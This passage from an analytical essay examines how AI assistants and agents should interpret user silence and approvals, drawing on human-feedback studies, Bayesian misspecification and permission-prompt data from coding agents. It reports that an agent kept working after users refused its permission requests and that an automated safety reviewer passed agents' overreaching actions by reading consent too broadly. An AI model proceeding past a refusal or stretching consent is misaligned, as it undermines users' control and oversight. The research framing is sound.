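| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

Each entry for silence has two terms because she can end up silent in two ways. After a correct filing, she may have judged it correct and said nothing, or mistakenly judged it wrong and still said nothing.

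Take a user who misjudges 5% of filings, rewards most of those that seem right and ignores most of those that seem wrong (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9):

P(silence if right) = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

P(silence if wrong) = 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

The likelihood ratio is 0.14/0.86, or about 0.16. The table compares her with three users who have the same error rate but other strategies, using Loftin and colleagues' names for the strategies. The last column gives the assistant's confidence in "Legal" after one silence, when that confidence started at 25%.

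| Feedback strategy | μ+ | μ− | P(silence if right) | P(silence if wrong) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 5% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 25% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.1 | 67% |
| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 25% |

Silence carries no information when μ+ equals μ−, whether the user is silent 10% of the time or 90%. When silence is rare, it can be very informative. Suppose the user comments on 90% of the filings that seem right to her and on every one that seems wrong (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0). She is then silent after 9.5% of right filings and 0.5% of wrong ones, a ratio of 19, which is the same as for an explicit reward.

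Trainers' errors weaken the evidence that silence provides. Loftin and colleagues estimated the error rate ε at 0.085 for the volunteers in their first two studies and at 0.034 in a study with paid online workers. For the reward-focused user above, those rates would give silence a ratio of 0.20 and 0.15, compared with 0.35 at ε = 0.2. One participant attributed errors to pressing the wrong buttons, and another to bad timing. The estimates cover only explicit reactions, because nobody can tell from a silence whether the person misjudged the action. If people tend to say nothing when they have missed a mistake, the real error rate behind their silences could be higher.

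Coding silence as 0 leaves its meaning open. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a learner could take a zero as a reason to keep the action, since 0 is better than −1, or as a reason to change it, since another action might have earned +1. In the first volunteer study, a numeric algorithm that skipped silent episodes learned the complete task in 17% of sessions, and one that counted them as 0 learned it in 19%, so the choice made little difference there. An algorithm built on the model above learned it in 53% of sessions, but it assumed μ+ = μ− and therefore also ignored silence, so its advantage came from how it used explicit feedback.

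### How often people reward, punish and stay silent

A rat appeared every two seconds while the volunteers taught the cartoon dog, and the volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues then counted how often each volunteer stayed silent after correct and incorrect moves. They called a session balanced if the volunteer reacted to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the incorrect ones, and inactive if she reacted to less than half of each. A session was reward-focused if she reacted to more than half of the correct moves but less than half of the incorrect ones, and punishment-focused if the reverse was true.

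They ran eight further studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The right-hand column adds up all eight.

| Feedback strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 613 (84%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 91 (13%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 7 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 17 (2%) |

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. The volunteers came from a university game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online dog-training communities, one of them a Facebook group for positive reinforcement. In the first volunteer study, 64 of the 144 sessions (44%) began reward-focused, and participants with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. In the second study, only four participants had no such experience, and 62 of the 83 sessions (75%)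 began reward-focused.

The Mechanical Turk figures have their own bias. Workers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to comment on everything. Loftin and colleagues also left out sessions in which the learner got less than half of the task right, to exclude people who had made no effort. This would also exclude anyone whose unusual strategy had confused the learner.

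Workers taught a learner that looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, and their mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the dog and the robot or between the snake and the arrow. When the dog cried out at each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% in the standard versions. Loftin and colleagues suggest that the cry made people more reluctant to punish. That is plausible, but the groups with the cry had only 25 and 46 sessions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

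Punishment-focused sessions were rare across the studies, at 13 out of 955. Interpreting silence as approval is correct for a punishment-focused person but wrong for a reward-focused one. But the participants were there to teach, and they had one simple action to judge at a time. Someone trying to get her own work done may well speak up only when something goes wrong, and these studies can't show how common that is.

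The labels are also too coarse to determine the likelihood ratio of silence. A user who ignores 40% of right filings and 5% of wrong ones counts as balanced, but with ε = 0.05 her silence is 5.7 times as likely if the filing was right as if it was wrong. A user who ignores 45% of right filings and 55% of wrong ones counts as reward-focused, but with the same ε the ratio is 0.83, so her silence is very weak evidence that the filing was wrong.

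*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) found a similar tendency towards praise in a different task. Twenty-two people pressed one button for good moves and another for bad ones while a robot arm tried to lower a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. About half did not react to some moves, and 90% gave slightly more positive feedback than the robot's moves deserved. Afterwards, most described themselves as balanced or reward-focused. Their estimates of their own positivity correlated with their behaviour, but their estimates of their delay, strictness and accuracy did not. People may therefore know whether they tend towards praise or criticism without being able to estimate the other three reliably.

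### When one person's silence changes its meaning

Loftin and colleagues split each session at its midpoint and classified the halves separately. In the first volunteer study, people kept the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, in 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused. These people may have started to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly right, to protect what it had learned.

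Two participants described such changes. One rewarded every correct move and ignored mistakes, then rewarded only some correct moves, at random, as the dog improved. The other didn't punish early mistakes, because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones. Huang and colleagues quote a participant who tolerated bad attempts at first and became more critical once the robot could do better.

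Suppose the user of the filing assistant goes through three such periods, with ε = 0.05 throughout. In her first week she praises good filings and forgives mistakes, so her silence has a ratio of 0.16. Later she still praises good filings but also criticises mistakes, and the ratio is 1. After a few months she takes good filings for granted and reacts only to mistakes, and the ratio is 6.1. She has wanted the same folders all along, but an assistant that learned the first ratio and kept it would now treat most of its correct filings as probable mistakes.

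The model doesn't account for such changes, although Loftin and colleagues say it could be extended to do so. A midpoint split also misses any change within one half, so it probably undercounts them. The sessions lasted until the volunteer decided the dog was trained, whereas an office assistant might work with the same person for years.

### Silence that isn't a judgement

Sometimes a person is silent because they never judged the action. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) assumes that at each step, appropriate feedback arrives with a fixed probability and is otherwise lost. Under this assumption, the learner should draw no conclusion from silence. The paper also models people who leave before training ends, and reports that earlier algorithms learned worse once the feedback stopped.

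Feedback can be lost at random even when the user follows a feedback strategy. If the reward-focused user looks at only half of the filings, chosen at random, she is silent after 57% of right filings and 93% of wrong ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second is then 0.61, up from 0.16 when she looks at every filing. Once she has gone home, the ratio is 1 whatever her strategy was, as it was for the user in a meeting.

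People may also stay silent on purpose, to see what the learner does by itself. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training, and asked how they would help. The researchers sorted the answers into five kinds of signal. One of these, *withholding*, is a deliberate decision not to interfere, either to encourage independence or to check whether the robot has finished learning. The participants couldn't intervene, so their answers are evidence only of what they say they would do.

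When a user gives no feedback, an assistant may learn more about its general performance than about its latest action. If she stopped commenting because the assistant has become reliable, her silence is evidence that it generally does well. But she may say nothing about the next document it files, whether the filing is right or wrong, and then her silence is no evidence about that document.

A teacher can also be silent because she doesn't know whether an action was good. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) compared simulated teachers in a grid with a safe route to the goal and a route lined with pits. One teacher commented only along the safe route, while another could comment anywhere. The learner did almost equally well with either, because it soon stopped leaving the safe route. A teacher's ignorance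 about some states does little harm if the learner rarely visits them and doesn't treat her silence there as a judgment.

Silence may also mean that an action was middling, which a model with only right and wrong actions can't represent. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot's attempts at Set, a card game in which a player looks for three cards that match by certain rules. Everyone had to score every attempt, so nobody could stay silent, but people scored failures differently. Nine gave credit only for picking cards that belonged to the solution, seven only for coming close to meeting the rules, and 20 for both. If they had been free to say nothing, one person might have praised a near miss and another might have stayed silent about the same one.

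### The Pac-Man experiment

Cederborg and colleagues directly tested how a learner should interpret silence. On average, their 26 volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the Pac-Man moves.

Each volunteer first played the game for five minutes and practised on one video. She then judged two five-minute videos with open-ended instructions, which explained the two keys but didn't mention silence. The researchers then told her that the study was really about how Pac-Man should handle missing feedback, and gave her one of two new sets of instructions. Thirteen volunteers were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were to criticise whenever it could have done better, stay silent when it did reasonably well, and praise only moves they were sure were the best. The other 13 were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They were to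 praise reasonable moves, stay silent about poor ones, and criticise only serious mistakes.

Each group then judged the same two videos again in mirror image, so that the moves were equivalent but looked new. The researchers had assigned people to groups to balance their skill at the game, how much feedback they gave and how positive it was. Finally, learners trained on each set of judgements played 1,000 games, and the average score measured how useful the judgements were.

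| Instructions about silence | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None (open-ended) | 462 | 413 |
| Silence will count as good | 447 | 371 |
| Silence will count as bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as good made their feedback less useful, about as useful as the simulated teacher's, while telling them it would count as bad changed little. The new instructions always came second, so tiredness might have contributed, but both groups judged the mirrored videos at the same stage and only one did much worse. The reported margins of error are small, partly because each volunteer's 30 learning runs are counted as separate samples. With 13 people in a group, a few unusual teachers could still have affected the results.

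The researchers also took the judgements from the open-ended condition and varied only whether the learner counted silences as "good", counted them as "bad", or left them out. Counting them as "good" worked best on both boards. It worked better than counting them as "bad" even when the judgements came from people who had been told that silence would count as bad.

One possible explanation is that people naturally use silence to mean "good" and instructions can't override the habit. Cederborg and colleagues consider this but also give a reason to doubt it. They trained learners on artificial data that labelled every move in the videos good, and on data that labelled every move bad. The all-good data worked significantly better, even though it contained no human judgement. The researchers had recorded the videos by playing the game themselves, and they sometimes won, whereas a player who moves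 at random almost always dies. A learner that favoured the recorded moves was therefore copying a fairly good player.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of the recorded moves were good and the volunteers were equally likely to be silent after good and bad ones. Silence would then carry no information (a likelihood ratio of 1), so after a silence the learner should believe there is an 80% chance that the move was good. But the policy-shaping rule starts every move at 50%. Ignoring the silence leaves the belief at 50%, while with C = 0.7, counting it as "good" raises the belief to 70% and counting it as "bad" lowers it to 30%. Counting silence as "good" comes closest to the correct 80% because the starting belief was too low.

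Now suppose the recorded player was a beginner who made the right move 25% of the time. The belief after a silence should be 25%. The rule still gives 70%, 50% and 30%, so "bad" comes closest. The people and their habits are the same as before, and only the quality of the play has changed.

Cederborg and colleagues conclude that they would need to repeat the experiment in tasks with a different balance of good and bad moves. They also suggest adapting the interpretation to each teacher, since silence might mean "acceptable" from one person, "wrong, but not seriously" from another, and nothing useful from a third.

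### Choosing a default

A designer therefore has to estimate the probability, before anyone could react, that the action was right, and how the person's silence changes that probability. The table combines the two, using the strategies from the earlier table with ε = 0.05. It assumes that an unknown person is equally likely to be any of the people behind the sessions in Loftin and colleagues' counts, and that everyone follows the pure form of their strategy.

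| Person who stays silent | Likelihood ratio | Belief after silence, from 25% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.16 | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| Unknown, with the volunteers' mix | 0.29 | 9% | 22% | 54% |
| Unknown, with the Mechanical Turk mix | 0.61 | 17% | 38% | 71% |
| Balanced | 1 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Punishment-focused | 6.1 | 67% | 86% | 96% |

With either mix, a first silence from a stranger is evidence against the action. But an action that was 80% likely to be right before the silence is still more likely right than wrong after it, so continuing can be sensible. This can reconcile the Pac-Man result with the finding that most people who favour one kind of feedback favour praise. The reason to continue, however, is the learner's earlier record. A learner that treats the silence as the reason will become more confident each time the person says nothing, when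 it should become slightly less confident.

The mixed ratios are rough because they come from short teaching sessions and idealised strategies, and they apply only to the first silence. A teacher who has been silent ten times in a row is more likely to be inactive or absent, so her eleventh silence is weaker evidence about the action.

When a designer knows little about the user, the safest starting point is a ratio of μ+ to μ− close to 1, combined with a realistic estimate of how often the system gets things right. Setting the two equal makes the learner ignore silences it could have learned from. Loftin and colleagues' learner with this setting needed more episodes in the second volunteer study, where reward-focused teachers were more common and explicit reactions presumably rarer. Mistaking a reward-focused teacher for a punishment-focused one is worse. In their simulations, a learner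 that did this usually failed to learn the task, while their I-SABL algorithm avoided the problem by estimating the teacher's strategy as it learned.

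## How default approval hides displeasure

Many systems don't estimate a user's feedback strategy. They treat silence as approval, a rule called *default approval*. A designer may choose this rule so that people don't have to confirm every step, or a learner may end up with it because nobody thought about how to interpret silence. Either way, the filing assistant records a success whenever the user leaves a contract where it is. The damage depends mostly on how many displeased users speak up.

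Suppose an assistant serves 1,000 people and its latest action displeases 300 of them. Only 10% of the displeased people complain, and 5% of the contented people complain too, perhaps because they hit the wrong button or were annoyed about something else.

| | Complain | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displeased | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Content | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Everyone | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

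Of the 935 people who said nothing, 270 (29%) are displeased. The figure was 30% before anyone reacted, so one person's silence should barely change the assistant's belief about her. A pleased person is about 1.06 times as likely to stay silent as a displeased one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90).

A learner that assumes 90% of displeased people complain expects only 30 of them to be among the silent. After the same silence, it puts the chance of displeasure at 30/(30 + 665), or about 4%. A learner that strictly assumes default approval puts it at zero. If half of the displeased people actually complain, the correct chance is 18%. Silence can therefore hide a lot of displeasure even in a fairly outspoken group.

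The learner's assumption also makes it misread complaints. Of the 65 people who complain, only 30 (46%) are displeased, but the learner would estimate the chance that a complainer is displeased at 270/(270 + 35), or 89%. It misses the 270 displeased people who don't complain, while overreacting to the few people who do.

### Why displeased people stay silent

Complaining takes effort and interrupts what the person was doing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant for programmers inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages but clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down only about 200 times (0.6%). The researchers also had a language model judge the tone of the messages that followed an answer. It found a negative tone in about 7% of all messages, or roughly 2,500, and a positive tone in about 1%. When the researchers checked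 a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels. There were more than ten times as many negative messages as ratings of either kind. These developers expressed their displeasure in their next request, so a learner that reads only the buttons would record most of it as silence.

Part of the effort of giving feedback is working out what to say. For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot makes a mistake. Several found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Others said that under time pressure they accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves, because that was faster than asking again. The chatbot then receives no complaint about an answer the person had to fix.

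The evidence on politeness is weaker. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people who had just used a chatbot. When asked for a rating, many gave a perfect 5. Scores based on their interview answers varied more, and a significant share were 1 ("bad") or 2 ("mediocre"). Politeness could explain the generous ratings, but a 5 also takes less thought than an accurate score. The interview scores were also generated by a program, not given by the users. The Google developers, by contrast, showed more displeasure than pleasure in their messages. People may be kinder when asked for an overall verdict than when they need a better answer right away.

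A person can't object to something she hasn't noticed. People tend to monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, which researchers call *automation complacency*. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how little they may catch. Claude Code is a coding agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission before many of these actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

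The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result while arguing for an automated replacement for these prompts. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop within sessions, which also fits what users report about themselves.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both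 hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

Some people stay silent because they expect a complaint to achieve nothing. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study said the chatbot apologised and then repeated the same answer. Another stopped giving feedback once the chatbot had got basic things wrong more than twice. Four of the five participants with little experience of complex tasks hadn't known they could give feedback.

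Even an explicit refusal can seem useless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several permission requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that it eventually stopped asking and continued the job. The agent may have found a permissible alternative, but the user couldn't tell. A user who has experienced this has less reason to refuse next time.

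Sharma and colleagues built a chatbot interface with aids for expressing feedback and asked 20 people to use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. So at least some of their silence in ordinary ChatGPT came from the difficulty of giving feedback rather than from contentment.

Finally, a displeased person may leave without saying anything. Under default approval, the learner counts this as approval of the last thing she saw. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' study described restarting a conversation, switching to another chatbot or giving up on a task after 15 to 20 minutes. In the Google data, developers whose messages were more negative over four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, and people stop using a tool for many reasons. The researchers also left out anyone who had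 made ten requests or fewer, so the data can't show how many people quit after a brief bad experience.

### When silence depends on displeasure

These reasons matter statistically because they determine which reactions are missing. If a faulty server loses half of all clicks, regardless of the feedback they record, the remaining clicks are still a fair sample. Statisticians call the lost clicks *missing completely at random*. The filing assistant can also account for the night filings its user never checks, because its records show when it filed them.

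Data are *missing not at random* when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. If a wrong folder annoys the user too little for her to click, her displeasure goes unrecorded because it is mild, and records of times or folders won't reveal it.

Suppose 200 of the 300 displeased people are mildly annoyed and 100 are badly upset, and that 4% of the annoyed people and 22% of the upset people complain. The annoyed people then make 8 complaints and the upset people make 22, for the same total of 30 as before. The upset people are a third of the displeased group but make nearly three quarters of the complaints. An assistant that treats the complaints as representative will conclude that its mistakes are rarer and more serious than they are.

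Default approval ignores this dependence because it fills every gap with the same value. It would be exactly right only if every displeased person spoke up, and it can move the learner's belief in the wrong direction. Suppose the assistant also has a thumbs-up button, and 40% of the contented people click it while none of the displeased ones do. The silent group now contains only 385 contented people and the same 270 displeased people. A silent person therefore has a 41% chance of being displeased, higher than the 30% the assistant started with, but default approval still records that person as satisfied.

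Discarding the silences doesn't solve the problem either. In the first example, it would leave the assistant with 65 complaints and no sign of the 665 satisfied people who said nothing.

*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in recommender systems, which choose the news or images a user sees. The learner had to infer from people's reactions whether they liked an item. With only two possible states, satisfied and dissatisfied, it sometimes pursued obviously negative reactions. Most people ignore most items, so a dislike can be as rare as a like. The learner could detect that a reaction was unusual but not whether it was good or bad.

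They added a third state for people who are indifferent or not paying attention. They also assumed that a fixed share α of dissatisfied reactions contains an unmistakably negative signal, and counted each one as −1/α. If α is 0.1, one such signal counts as −10, which also accounts for the dissatisfied reactions that don't contain one.

Unlike default approval, this method accounts for displeased people who stay silent. But the designer has to choose α, and the method assumes that the people who give the signal are a random sample of all dissatisfied people. That assumption fails in the example with mild and serious displeasure, so the method would correct for the number of missing complaints but still get their severity wrong.

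### What approval rates can and cannot show

Coding agents now produce large amounts of data on approval. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, looked at how often people object in other ways.

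| What users did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | Anthropic |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns | *SWE-chat* |
| Corrected the agent after it had finished | after about 46% of the user's prompts | *SWE-chat* |
| Rated an answer with a thumb | 0.6% of messages | Nam and colleagues |

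At a permission prompt, users decide whether the agent may take one step, and most steps are harmless. They judge the result later, when they can see it, so the first row doesn't mean that 97% of users are satisfied. Subtracting one row's rate from another's would be meaningless, because the rows come from different groups of people and count different things, since one request can lead to many permission prompts. But *SWE-chat* shows that users who rarely stop an agent often find something to correct afterwards.

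Corrections don't directly measure displeasure either. A developer may be delighted with a first draft and still ask for changes. Someone who rejects a plan may have thought of a better idea while reading it. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they scrutinise plans more closely, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic's experiment can be used to estimate how much information an approval carries. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they approve 98% of harmless ones, an approval is about 1.13 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one (0.98/0.864). If 1% of commands are dangerous, an approval lowers the chance that a particular command is dangerous from 1% to 0.9%. After 50 prompts, when testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, the ratio falls to 1.03. These clicks are explicit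 approvals, but they give the learner little more information than silence does. A refusal is still informative because, at the 86.4% approval rate, it is about seven times as likely for a dangerous command as for a harmless one.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved without much thought because of a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

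Anthropic found this kind of overreading in its automated reviewer, a model that checks whether an agent's action is safe and authorised by the user. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the reviewer approved 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had only approved a similar action earlier.

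Besides the 0.6% rating rate at Google, Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained feedback. Rates this low are compatible with almost any level of satisfaction. Because users normally give a chatbot no feedback, most of what the learner believes about them will come from its rule for interpreting silence.

### The case for default approval

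Asking about everything also uses up the attention people need to catch mistakes. Suppose one action in a hundred is a mistake that would waste an hour of the user's time. If she catches 90% of mistakes, each prompt saves her 32 seconds on average. If she catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it saves her 5 seconds, and at the 5% rate after 50 prompts it saves less than 2. Reading a prompt properly could easily take longer than that. Each additional prompt also makes her less attentive to the next one, so she may catch more mistakes if the system asks less often.

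People who face too many prompts may also switch them all off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user what she was approving. For instance, a short command to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes well, but they do show that prompts offer little protection when people can't understand them.

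A designer can reduce the number of questions without giving up all control. One way is to run the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can do limited damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Another is Anthropic's automated reviewer, which lets an action proceed unless it looks risky. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers, though it is easy to do better than a person who approves almost everything. It had a 17% miss rate on real cases, and Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to working systems.

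Experienced users may also keep control by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This would fit a shift from approving each step to supervising the work as a whole. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

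The evidence that watching makes up for automatic approval is mixed, though. Experienced users are the people who stayed, so the study's findings about them leave out anyone who tried the agent, disliked it and left. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers watch an agent's output and intervene when needed, mostly because it has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed too much (51%). Only 34% had stepped in over a risky command. They found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom compensate by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards, and in many comparisons more freedom went with less review. Developers who watch the output may therefore catch a mistake in the code but miss a harmful command that leaves no trace there.

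Default approval is safe only when people notice what displeases them, can easily say so, and usually do. Suppose again that an action displeases 30% of people and that 5% of the contented ones complain. For the chance of displeasure after a silence to be as low as 5%, about 88% of the displeased people must speak up. If they notice the problem 90% of the time, can easily report it in 90% of those cases, and do report it in 90% of the cases where reporting is easy, only 73% of them speak up, and the chance of displeasure after a silence is still 11%. To bring that chance down to 5%, each of the three rates would have to be about 96%.

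A driver supervising a car can come close to this, because she sees the obstacle, her hands are near the wheel, and she has every reason to use it. The user of the filing assistant is unlikely to, because she may not discover a misplaced contract for months. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight is in a similar position.

A learner can act on silence under looser conditions than it can learn from it, because a good record can justify carrying on, especially when the user can easily undo a mistake. Similar reasoning applies to Claude Code's automated mode, which edits files inside a project without a check because the user can review and reverse the edits later.

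## Why more feedback may not correct a wrong feedback model

A wrong feedback model would do little lasting harm if further reactions eventually exposed it. A Bayesian learner can recover from a poor first guess about what a person wants, because evidence eventually outweighs the prior. But it uses the feedback model to decide what each reaction is evidence for, so a mistake there affects every update. To study this problem by itself, suppose that the learner only watches and its actions don't affect which reactions it sees. (A learner that acts on a mistake may also cut off the evidence against it.)

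### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Suppose that 30% of users are displeased, 10% of the displeased users complain, and contented users never complain. Then 3% of all users complain. A learner that assumes 90% of displeased users complain works backwards from that figure:

estimated share of displeased users = 0.03 / 0.9 = 3.3%

The table shows what happens as the learner observes more people. The learner starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and exactly 3% of users complain each time.

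| Users observed | Complaints | Learner's 95% range for the displeased share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.2% to 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.3% to 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% to 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 3.2% to 3.5% |

The true figure of 30% lies outside the range from the first row, and more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to Bayesian beliefs in general when the model is wrong. Under certain conditions, the learner's belief ends up inside a limited set of possibilities. That set depends on the model, on what the prior allows, and on how the data really arise. If the model is correct, the set contains only the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe where beliefs go when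 the prior may exclude the truth: they concentrate near the possibilities with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from it. If p(x) is the true probability of reaction x and q(x) is the probability under some hypothesis, the divergence is:

D(p‖q) = sum over all reactions x of p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)]

A hypothesis's divergence measures how much worse, on average, it predicts a reaction than the true probabilities do. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. When a learner compares two hypotheses with divergences D₁ and D₂, n observations typically multiply the odds in favour of the first by about exp[n × (D₂ − D₁)].

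In the complaint example, the learner's feedback model predicts that 3% of users will complain if 3.3% are displeased, so the 3.3% hypothesis has a divergence of zero. The model predicts that 27% will complain under the true hypothesis, that 30% are displeased, which gives a divergence of 0.21. If the learner considered the two hypotheses equally likely before it saw any feedback, then after three complaints from 100 users it favours 3.3% over 30% by more than a billion to one.

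A learner with a wrong model doesn't always settle on one answer. Berk's 1966 paper includes an example in which beliefs never converge, and the policy-shaping rule can do the same. Suppose the user clicks at random, but the rule assumes that her labels are correct 70% of the time. The learner then expects 70% approvals if the action is good and 30% if it is bad. The actual rate of 50% is equally far from both, with a divergence of 0.087 from each, so the learner never settles on either hypothesis.

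When clicks are random, the gap between approvals and disapprovals tends to widen as they accumulate, so the learner's belief doesn't stay near 50%. The learner is at least 95% sure of one answer or the other about a third of the time after ten clicks, and about 98% of the time after 10,000. Later clicks can still make it equally sure of the opposite answer.

Complaint counts behave more smoothly. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which beliefs converge to a single point even if the model is wrong. It also shows that exponential models, which include models of simple yes-or-no counts, behave well under mild assumptions. For complaint counts, behaving well only means that the learner's estimate moves steadily towards 3.3%.

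A designer could catch the random clicker by comparing the learner's predictions with the actual clicks. In 100 clicks, the clicker would approve about 50 times, while the learner would expect about 70 or 30 approvals, a gap of more than four standard deviations. Bayes' rule doesn't make this check, because it only compares the hypotheses on the learner's list with one another. In the complaint example, even this check would reveal nothing wrong, because the learner predicts the number of complaints perfectly.

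### When two explanations fit the same feedback

Even if the learner estimates the share of displeased users who complain instead of assuming it is 90%, it can infer from complaints only the product of that share and the share of users who are displeased. If 3% of all users complain, for example, 30% could be displeased with 10% of them complaining, or 6% with 50% complaining, or 100% with 3% complaining. If the learner initially treats every value of each share as equally likely, its 95% range for displeasure would run from 3.3% to 92%, even with unlimited users.

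This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether two explanations could be distinguished with unlimited data. The uncertain learner is better off than the one that assumed 90%, because its range includes the true value, but more complaint counts won't make it more certain.

The same problem can leave a learner unable to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite. Suppose a user praises 90% of the contracts she finds under "Legal" and 10% of those she finds anywhere else. She may want contracts under "Legal" and use praise to mean "good", or she may want them anywhere else and use praise to mean "bad". Both explanations give every reaction the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. After a million reactions, a learner will still have the odds it started with, whether those were 99 to 1 for the first explanation or even.

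The choice formula has the same symmetry because it depends on the product β × r, so changing the sign of both β and the reward r leaves every choice probability unchanged. A person who reliably chooses what she likes therefore has the same choice probabilities as someone with the opposite tastes who reliably chooses what she dislikes.

The second explanation sounds absurd, but to reject it the learner needs a starting assumption like Loftin and colleagues', that a reward counts in favor of an action.

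### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

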